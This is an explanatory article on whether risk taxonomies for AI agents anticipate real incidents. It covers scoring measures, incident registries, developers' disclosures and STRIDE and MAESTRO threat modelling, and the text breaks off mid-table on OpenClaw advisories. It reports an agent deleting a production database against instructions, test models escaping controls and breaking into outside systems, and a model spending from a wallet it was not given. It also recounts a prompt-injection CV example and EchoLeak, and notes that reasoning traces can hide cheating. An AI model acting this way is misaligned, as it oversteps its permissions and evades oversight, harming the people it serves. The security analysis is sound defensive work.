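# Which risk taxonomies for agentic AI anticipate the incidents that occur

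## What it means for a taxonomy to anticipate an incident

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a kind of system can cause or suffer harm. Academics, standards bodies and security companies have published dozens of these lists for AI. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count by the research group MIT FutureTech of at least 74 risk frameworks. Some of the newer lists cover agents specifically. There is now a record of real agent failures, so we can ask how well the lists serve their purpose, which is to get people to look in the right place before a failure happens there.

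Whether a taxonomy anticipates an incident matters most to people who must decide what to test and guard against. A company about to connect an agent to its customer database has limited time for testing and can add only so many safeguards, so it will mostly focus on dangers that someone has already written down. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. According to *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the provider separated its development databases from its production ones only after the deletion. Separating them is an ordinary software precaution that required no new theory of AI risk, only a reason for someone to check whether it was in place.

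### Agents, attacks and accidents

An agent works in a loop. In each round the model plans and may call a tool (a search engine, a database, an email account, a program that runs code), and the tool's result goes into the next round. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI company Anthropic introduced this common standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, observe that MCP makes tools easy to add, but the tools can then interact in ways that are hard to foresee.

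The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which text reaches a model as data and the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does. Older kinds of software can enforce a separation between data and instructions, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which is why David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

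Many harms are no-attacker failures, meaning they come from the agent's own action, with no hostile input. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user books a clinic appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in its email to the user's coworkers, reveals what the appointment is for. A second model could check outgoing mail for sensitive details, but Doshi and colleagues note that the developer would have had to anticipate the problem to add that check.

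Here, an incident is a recorded event in which an agent caused or suffered harm, or nearly did. A vulnerability disclosure is a published report of a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not it has led to harm. Kumar and colleagues compare the Replit deletion with EchoLeak, a June 2025 demonstration in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything. They code the deletion as realised harm because a real party lost data. They code EchoLeak as demonstrated, since they found no documented harm to a customer.

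Two public catalogues, CVE and CWE, distinguish individual flaws from kinds of flaw. The British government guide *Performing a security risk assessment* describes CVE as "a catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities", and each vulnerability has its own entry. CWE lists the types of weakness behind them. For example, a CVE entry might record a vulnerability in one version of an email program, while the matching CWE entry would describe the general mistake that caused it, which other programmers will also make.

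### One assistant, three ways of listing its risks

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI office assistant that reads email, searches files, queries the company database and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). The user must confirm some actions through an approval prompt, and the assistant takes the rest without asking.

To build an architecture-based taxonomy, analysts go through a system's components and connections and ask what can go wrong at each. For the assistant, these are the mailbox, the file search, the database account, the shell, the approval prompt and the links between them. STRIDE works this way, checking each part for six kinds of threat. So does MAESTRO, which divides an agentic system into seven layers and is one of the frameworks described in *MCPThreatHive* (2026).

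A threat-based taxonomy lists what attackers do or the weaknesses they exploit. The analyst starts with a list of threats, such as hidden instructions, hostile add-ons and stolen passwords, and asks which of them would work on the assistant. The top-ten lists from OWASP, a software security foundation, are a familiar example.

A hazard-based taxonomy starts from a loss the company will not accept, such as the disappearance of its customer records, and works back to the actions and conditions that lead to it, with or without an attacker. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how to do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst takes each action the system can command and asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, wrong, mistimed or out of order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.

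The distinction between risk methods that start from a system's parts and those that start from the whole predates AI agents. CyBOK's *Risk Management & Governance* (2021) reproduces British guidance that recommends component-driven methods for simpler systems with well-understood connections, and system-driven methods for breaches that arise from the interaction of many parts and have no single point of failure. An assistant that chooses its own sequence of tools looks much more like the second kind of system, which is a reason to expect hazard-based lists to do well on agents, though so far this is only an expectation.

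### Filing an incident and predicting one

The Replit deletion is easy to classify after the fact. A competent analyst could defend filing it under "tool misuse", "excessive permissions", "failure to follow instructions" or "rogue behaviour". Predicting it would have meant starting from the category alone. A tester at the company who read the words "tool misuse" in June 2025 might have done nothing in particular. If the entry had read "an agent with permission to delete production data does so unprompted", the tester would have checked the permissions.

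The usual standards for a good taxonomy mostly concern how well it classifies objects. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists seven, which Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen consolidated in 2023, including comprehensiveness (every object in the domain has a place), mutual exclusiveness (no object has two places) and reliability (different people put the same object in the same place). All seven are sensible, but none requires the categories to have existed before the objects did.

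Whether a category would have led someone to look depends on what people would have done. No formula can settle that, but several quantities are relevant. Suppose a taxonomy has $k$ categories and there are $N$ incidents, of which $n_j$ fit category $j$.

**Coverage** is the share of incidents that fit at least one category:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{incidents that fit at least one category}}{N}$$

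Coverage is sometimes measured against a list of threats instead of actual incidents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats and found that the best reached 65.3% coverage. They had compiled the threats with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer, so the percentage measures how much a framework overlaps with their list. A framework could score well without having been tested against any incident.

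**Specificity** is how far a category narrows down where to look and what to change. It resists direct measurement, but two ratios give warning when it is low:

$$\text{categories per incident} = \frac{\sum_j n_j}{\text{incidents that fit at least one category}}$$

$$\text{largest share} = \frac{\max_j n_j}{N}$$

Kumar and colleagues assigned categories from OWASP's top ten for agents to all 451 in-scope records in their registry, making 964 assignments, or 2.14 per record. The categories therefore overlap a good deal in use, though this is not a fault in itself, since a single failure can have several causes. Although every in-scope record received a category, they caution that "coverage is not independent validation", and coding rules alone determined the categories for 175 of the records.

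**The share of listed risks that have occurred** by a date $t$ turns the question round and starts from the list:

$$\text{occurred}(t) = \frac{\text{categories with at least one incident by } t}{k}$$

A low value may mean that the list includes risks that aren't real. It may also mean that the harms are slow, that nobody reports them, or that people read the list and took precautions. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that, for AI in general, socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks researchers had described but 4% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. They attribute the gap to the researchers' foresight, because slow harms seldom make the news. That could well be right, but an incident database is not enough to confirm it.

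**Rank agreement** compares the order in which people expected the categories to occur with the order in which they did. Spearman's coefficient is the common choice. With $d_j$ as the difference between category $j$'s predicted rank and its observed rank, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Figures from Rao and colleagues illustrate this, though they compared shares and did not calculate ranks. They counted the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The numbers for five of their categories are below.

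| Category | Developers' risk mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Only misinformation and malicious use swap ranks, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. This score overstates how well developers anticipated the harm, because they gave malicious use 4% of their mentions when it made up 22% of the harm. Researchers came closer, at 17%. Rank agreement is useful only when reported with the shares.

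The 0.9 also does not measure prediction, because Rao and colleagues collected the model cards in July 2024, when the incident database had already been public for years. Some developers were presumably describing things they had read about in the news.

An incident therefore tests a taxonomy only if it happened after the taxonomy was published, and only against the wording the taxonomy had at the time (**the date rule**). The rule applies to every measure above when it is used to assess foresight. A lot of published validation breaks this rule, because incidents are an obvious source of material for building taxonomies. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) tabulates how earlier taxonomies were developed. The methods include literature reviews, expert workshops and the annotation of past incidents, with 41 incidents annotated for the AI Incident Database's own taxonomy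 and about 100 for the one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) built its taxonomy partly from recorded incidents. It matched 8,356 machine-generated risk scenarios about AI agents at work, 11 recorded agent failures and 222 workplace incidents against an existing taxonomy. It then looked for themes in the unmatched items and extended the taxonomy to cover them, ending with 15 categories and 44 sub-categories. This is a good way to build a taxonomy, but high coverage of those 222 incidents would be a result of the construction, not evidence of foresight. Most records in an incident registry raise the same difficulty when the taxonomy is newer than they are. For example, the OWASP list that Kumar and colleagues used dates from December 2025, and their records begin in 2022.

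### A list with one category

Suppose two people each write a risk list for the office assistant, and over the following year the company records ten incidents. The first list has one entry: "something goes wrong". The second has five:

1. Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send data outside the company.
2. The assistant deletes or overwrites database records with no hostile input.
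3. A user approves a harmful shell command out of habit.
4. An add-on connected through MCP turns out to be hostile.
5. One assistant's error spreads to others.

Four of the ten incidents fit the first of these entries, three the second, two the third, one the fourth and none the fifth. The two approvals out of habit both began with hidden instructions in an email, so each counts under two entries. In total, eight incidents fit at least one entry and two fit none. The predicted order for the longer list, from most to least common, was hidden instructions, hostile add-ons, deletions, careless approvals and spreading errors.

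| Measure | "Something goes wrong" | Five-entry list |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10/10 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Categories per incident | 10/10 = 1 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Largest share | 10/10 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Listed risks that occurred | 1/1 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Rank agreement | undefined | 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 |

The one-entry list scores higher than the five-entry list on coverage and on the share of risks that occurred. Its categories can't overlap, and it satisfies the date rule because anybody could have written it decades ago. Its flaw shows only in the largest share and in the rank formula, which divides by zero when there is just one category. Yet the list predicts nothing, because saying that something will go wrong doesn't rule out any possible incident or help a tester decide where to start. The five-entry list missed two incidents and got the order partly wrong, but a tester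 could use it right away to plant instructions in a test email and check whether the database account needs the right to delete.

Some taxonomies end with a broad category for everything else, which guarantees full coverage in the same way that a list with a single all-inclusive entry would. *Antipatterns in Software Classification Taxonomies* (2022) calls this a "sink category" and reports that it is very common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved question whether incident categories can be exhaustive and mutually exclusive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

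### The taxonomy that classified all 133 incidents

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorts the risks of AI systems into nine domains with 53 sub-threats, so that companies can put a monetary figure on each. To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler applied it to 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, and all of them fitted. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%), which leaves nine incidents for the other six domains. Huwyler suspects that bias and drift (the slow decay of a model's accuracy) are rare in the data because companies don't disclose such failures.

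This is a fair result for a test of whether incidents can be sorted into the taxonomy's categories, though Huwyler gives no figure for agreement between coders. The paper's methods section also lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most prevalent failures and dates the incidents to 2019–2025, which is inconsistent with the results.

Huwyler's validation fails the date rule as a test of foresight. The literature search ran to November 2025, the month the incidents end, so the taxonomy is newer than practically all the incidents it was used to classify. Huwyler also used the Incident Database to decide which sub-threats to put first, then validated the taxonomy against the same database.

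The bigger problem is the breadth of the misuse domain, which holds 61% of the incidents. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules), deepfakes, disinformation campaigns, abuse by bots, staff using AI tools without permission, and backdoor attacks from the user's side. These have different culprits and victims and share almost no defences. The company with the office assistant needs to know about prompt injection and can ignore deepfakes for this purpose, but Huwyler reports counts only for whole domains, so the company can't tell how many of the 81 misuse incidents were of each kind. The incidents also come from all kinds of AI, and many may not have involved an agent.

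The Replit deletion happened within the period Huwyler covers, so it is a useful test case. The closest category is probably "unreliable outputs", whose sub-threats are factual hallucination, source fabrication, logical inconsistency, incorrect summarisation and unsafe content generation. An analyst could classify the deletion there fairly easily, but someone reading that list beforehand would be unlikely to check whether a coding agent could reach the production database.

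Researchers could still test Huwyler's taxonomy properly because its text is public and dated. They would have to keep the 2025 wording of the 53 sub-threats, use only incidents from after 17 November 2025, and publish the count for each sub-threat, including zeros.

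## What the public records of agent failures contain

Researchers can test a taxonomy only against recorded failures, so the result depends partly on who keeps the records and which incidents they accept. Much of the public record comes from journalists, security researchers and AI developers, who notice different things and have different reasons to publish.

### Databases built from news reports

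Four well-known collections cover AI in general. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review the reports and group those about the same event. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026). Nearly every entry has a date, an alleged deployer and a harmed party, but the fields for technical cause are optional and editors seldom fill them in.

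People also compile the AIAAIC repository by hand, and it includes controversies as well as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to find and cluster news stories. It calls an event an incident if harm followed and a hazard if harm plausibly could have followed, so EchoLeak, which has no documented victim, would be a hazard. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, domain and severity but adds no events of its own, so an incident that appears in both still has only one source.

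None of the four was designed for agents. Kumar and colleagues compared them and found that none requires an entry to state how the agent was involved, which tools it could use or whether a safeguard worked. Slow harms seldom make the news and are also hard to record. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* points out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, but a harm like the slow loss of people's creative skills does not happen on a particular date.

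### Flaws that researchers report

A researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the vendor privately, and the vendor fixes it before the details become public. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), after researchers reported it this way. GitHub publishes its own advisories for open-source software. Some finders reserve the right to disclose a flaw without the vendor's consent. OpenAI's policy for flaws in other people's software, for example, lets the company inform government response teams or the public in certain circumstances.

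The number of these reports depends on how many people are looking, and where. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, so a company that invites reports can look worse than one that ignores them. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities on the public site of the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 or 2023.

### What developers disclose about their own agents

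In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their controls, reached the internet and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. It then set up a public page for cases of misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, from 26 June, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. OpenAI published parts of the model's written reasoning, in which the model considered whether it had permission and then justified the payment by describing the money as "effectively abandoned".

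A database built from news stories would rarely have that kind of detail, but OpenAI chooses what goes on the page. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, explains how it chooses. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer.

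Those targets help only once somebody has noticed the case. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October happened in June, and Forlini reports that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. The delay complicates the date rule, because a taxonomy published in July 2026 would seem to precede a June case disclosed in October. Even the event dates can be uncertain. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 cases to January, but Fried and Sabin had already reported one from the previous October. OWASP's list for agents was published between those dates, in December 2025.

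OpenAI also did not disclose a case it knew about. In May 2026 its agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI explained that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is an especially bad reason to leave an incident out of counts by category, because it removes the repeats that would show a category is common.

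On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported more affected sites, including Vanderbilt University's. The university's public statistics page showed agents requesting a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes such cases at Anthropic too, in which models escaped a test environment.

Reporting laws leave most disclosure to developers' discretion. Sidhu and colleagues describe what two of these laws cover. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 covers certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune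 (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover OpenAI's recent cases. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly.

### The Agent Incident Registry

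The Agent Incident Registry draws on news, vulnerability reports and developers' disclosures. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE and GitHub advisories, and court records, and gathered 602 candidates. The curator looked for shared identifiers, quotations, vendors, dates and titles to find records of the same event, then merged 115 duplicates. This left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The registry excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output, and jailbreaks that produced only text and no concrete security failure.

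Each record needs at least one source page that the curator could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. Another 52 leads failed this test and are excluded from the statistics. The rule keeps out rumours, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. Thirty records rely on secondary reports. Each event or campaign also gets only one record, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims can count the same as one deleted database.

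Each record includes who acted. In 380 records, the agent itself took the consequential action, which includes fetching a hostile link without a person choosing to. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in 2 a person only received a response from it. These categories are often hard to tell apart, and Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable. Of the records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, though that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are classified.

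A separate label describes how each event came to light:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack or attempt) | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

This pattern is unsurprising because a failure with no attacker usually becomes public when it harms someone, while researchers who demonstrate an attack normally avoid harming anyone. There are exceptions, including a demonstration that ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

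Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. One curator made or settled all the initial labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed independently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* used a stricter procedure for its 499 incidents. Two coders trained together on a tenth of the sample, coded the rest separately and resolved their disagreements. But where a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. The registry never assumes harm, so harm figures from the two datasets are not comparable.

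### How the mix of sources sets the headline figure

For their main results, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which the system was generative AI and the agent acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This does not mean that one in four agent failures hurts somebody.

Their breakdown shows where the number comes from. In-the-wild events and no-attacker failures make up 94 of the 336 records, and 78 of those 94 (83%) involved realised harm. The other 242 are responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, with three cases of realised harm (1.2%). If $w$ is the share of records in the first group, then

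$$\text{share with realised harm} = 0.83\,w + 0.012\,(1-w)$$

Here $w$ is 0.28, so the figure is 24%. If researchers had published another 242 harmless findings, it would have dropped to 14% even though agents behaved the same.

The share of records with realised harm can just as easily rise when sources are excluded. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and without it the share rises from 24% to 31%. The ten largest source sites supplied 170 records. Without those ten, 67 of the remaining 166 records involve realised harm, or 40%. The 40% is no closer to a true rate than the 24%, because it reflects another arbitrary mix of sources.

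The same effect can exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm. Among the 336 records, realised harm appears in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some groups were too small for a reliable estimate, but most of the gap disappeared. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but these records aren't enough to establish that it does.

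Disclosures and demonstrations account for 285 of the 487 records, so a taxonomy's score on the whole registry depends mostly on what security researchers chose to investigate. A list of attacks should do well on such a sample. Its score on the 92 failures that involved no attacker could be quite different, and a single coverage figure would not show the difference.

### The missing denominator

To estimate how often agents fail, someone would have to know how many agents are running and how much they do. No public record supplies this. The number of recorded incidents in a category, $R$, is roughly

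$$R = N \times p \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of times agents carry out the relevant kind of task, $p$ is the chance that a run ends in that failure, and $q$ is the chance that the failure becomes public. A taxonomy's users mostly care about $p$, but the databases give them only $R$.

The number of public records can be a poor guide to how often agents fail. Suppose coding agents carry out ten million tasks and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong. If half of those 100 failures become public, there are 50 records. Suppose hospital agents carry out only 100,000 tasks, but one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. That is also 100 failures, but if hospitals are discreet and only a fifth become public, there are 20 records. A reader of the database would think coding agents were the bigger problem, although a hospital agent is 100 times as likely to fail badly on any given task.

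Attacks that a safeguard stopped are also missing. In 390 of the 487 registry records, the sources do not state whether a safeguard worked, and Kumar and colleagues observe that successful controls are seldom reported. If a filter catches every hidden instruction sent to the office assistant, the public record is the same as if nobody had sent any. Dropping a category from a list because it has few recorded incidents could therefore be a mistake.

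The number of unreported failures is unknown, but there are signs that it is high. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Failures that only a person would notice are easy to miss. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. Near-miss reports would not be enough to calculate a failure rate either. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation and warns that its reports cannot show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more frequent.

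The registry probably also misses incidents reported in other languages. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and did not record where events took place, so readers cannot tell from the registry how many such incidents are missing.

One well-documented record is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, which helps people decide what to test, but the number of such records is much weaker evidence about what to test first.

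### The facts needed to find a cause

Public records mostly describe outcomes, which makes incidents hard to file under the many taxonomy entries that name a cause. For example, an analyst has to know what the agent had permission to do before filing an incident under "excessive permissions". The registry's tool-access field is "unknown" in all 487 records.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where an accident is traced through a chain of causes that may begin long before anyone makes a mistake. The paper divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are present every time the agent is used, such as its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual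 factors are the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The paper uses this term only to describe behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

Suppose the office assistant deletes the company's customer records. At least five explanations are possible, and each needs its own evidence:

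| Possible cause | Kind of factor | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| An update changed the assistant's standing instructions | System | Change logs |
| The database account had a right to delete that the task did not require | Contextual | Tool permissions |
| An email contained a hidden instruction | Contextual | A log of everything the model read |
| The assistant overlooked a warning from the database | Cognitive | Tool output and the assistant's next actions |
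| The assistant registered an instruction to leave the records alone and overrode it | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning |

A news report could describe all five in the same sentence, but they need different remedies, and a good taxonomy would put them in different categories.

Public information explains only part of the EchoLeak incident. Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the instructions hidden in the email nor blocked the data from leaving, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for the user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help with the first problem but probably not the second. To settle the question, they would need Copilot's activity logs and the model's reasoning. To judge Microsoft's repair, they would also need documentation of its defences before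 and after.

Developers hold most of this evidence, and they don't always keep it for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. OpenAI took more than two months to discover the cryptocurrency payment of 26 June, which happened in its own testing, where it still had the logs. If a customer's agent had made the payment under a 30-day policy and discovery had taken as long, the logs would already have been deleted.

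A model's written reasoning is also not fully reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it does not always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. More recently, Fortune reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour.

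These gaps bias any attempt to score the taxonomies against public incidents towards threat-based lists. Applying such a list mainly requires information about how an attack began, which is what the records describe best. Kumar and colleagues could assign a specific starting point, such as a prompt injection, a malicious component or an agent acting unprompted, in 374 of the registry's 487 records. A hazard analysis requires information about why the agent was able to take the harmful action, and the records contain very little of it. Only 97 have information about how a safeguard performed, and none specifies the agent's tool access.

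## Architecture-based taxonomies and the OpenClaw advisories

Architecture-based taxonomies start from how a system is built, which public records of failures seldom describe. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, is an exception. Anyone can read its code, and its maintainers have published hundreds of security advisories, which are vulnerability disclosures that usually come with a fix. An outsider can therefore list OpenClaw's components and check which ones had flaws.

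### From a diagram to a list of threats

STRIDE is a long-established way to produce such a list for ordinary software. The analyst starts by drawing a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the diagram's four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. For the office assistant, the external entities are the employee and people who send email from outside. The processes are the assistant itself, the approval prompt and the shell. The data stores are the mailbox, the files and the customer database.

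Next, the analyst marks the trust boundaries, the lines between zones with different levels of privilege. One runs between outside senders and the mailbox, because anyone can send an email. Another runs between the assistant and the shell, because a shell command can do far more damage than a written reply.

The analyst then asks about the same six kinds of threat throughout the diagram. They are spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). In one common version, a process gets all six questions, an external entity gets spoofing and repudiation, and a store or flow gets tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. If the assistant's diagram has 12 data flows, that makes

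$$2 \times 2 + 3 \times 6 + 3 \times 3 + 12 \times 3 = 67 \text{ questions}$$

Another version saves effort by asking only about interactions, particularly those that cross a boundary. Either way, the results look something like this:

| Kind of threat | Place in the diagram | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Outside sender to mailbox | A stranger poses as the finance director and asks for the payroll file |
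| Tampering | Mailbox to assistant | Hidden text in an email changes what the assistant does |
| Repudiation | Assistant to database | The log shows only the assistant's account, so nobody can prove which employee asked for a change |
| Information disclosure | Assistant to outgoing mail | Customer records leave the company as an attachment |
| Denial of service | Assistant | A crafted email sends the assistant into a loop that uses up its budget |
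| Elevation of privilege | Approval prompt to shell | A command that looks harmless in the prompt starts a second one with full rights |

A tester could act on any of these entries. Their specificity comes almost entirely from the diagram, since a tester can do very little with the word "tampering" until it is attached to the path from the mailbox to the assistant. The quality of the diagram therefore limits the usefulness of an architecture-based taxonomy, and the analyst will ask no questions about a component they forget to draw.

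Prompt injection fits STRIDE awkwardly. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six threat categories but reinterprets them, so that elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking a model. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", for prompt injection, unsafe tool use and the subversion of an agent's reasoning. The new category covers prompt injection explicitly, but it loses some specificity by grouping several quite different problems together.

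### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that STRIDE is a good start but leaves out attacks on machine learning, the unpredictability of autonomous agents and the effects of agents on one another. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, supplies a ready-made architecture of seven layers and a list of threats for each:

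| Layer | What it contains | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model itself | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document retrieval | An attacker alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits developers use to build agents | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An attacker hijacks computing power |
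| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Sensitive data leaks into a log |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | An attacker evades a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents, their users and marketplaces | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |

The analyst divides the system into these layers, reviews each layer's threats, then looks for threats that cross layers. The last three steps are to rate each threat by likelihood and impact, plan defences, and implement and monitor them.

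MAESTRO mainly adds places that a hurried analyst could leave off a data-flow diagram. The company with the office assistant might easily draw the mailbox and forget the monitoring log, where copies of customers' details could pile up. But MAESTRO also includes many entries that the company can do little about, such as the theft of its supplier's model.

The layers list 50 threats in all, with a fair amount of repetition. Denial of service, for instance, appears in four layers. None of the 50 is called prompt injection, which Huang mentions only in a later set of examples, as a threat to conversational agents. It could fit under "input validation attacks" in layer 3 or "adversarial examples" in layer 1, but a reader who had never heard of prompt injection probably wouldn't learn about it from either.

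Huang lists five cross-layer threats separately. In one scenario, an attacker breaks in through the infrastructure and plants bad data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. A later playbook, MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, combines 15 threats from OWASP with further threats for each layer and adds 12 "blindspot" threats that neither list had covered adequately. Eleven of the 12 affect more than one layer. In one of these, the description of a tool connected through MCP changes after the user has approved it, which involves both the agent framework and the ecosystem of outside tools.

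### Ten attack surfaces in OpenClaw

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can run commands, read files and browse the web on their computers. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days of going viral in late January 2026.

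Security researchers arrived along with the users. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 190 advisories between 31 January and 25 February. A coordinated audit produced the first 73, and the other 117 came in the eight days from 18 February, while the maintainers were still fixing the earlier flaws. The study sorts advisories by attack surface, meaning the part of the system where an attacker can interact with it, and it lists ten:

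| Attack surface | What it covers | Advisories by 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| Command policy | The rules on which shell commands may run | 46 |
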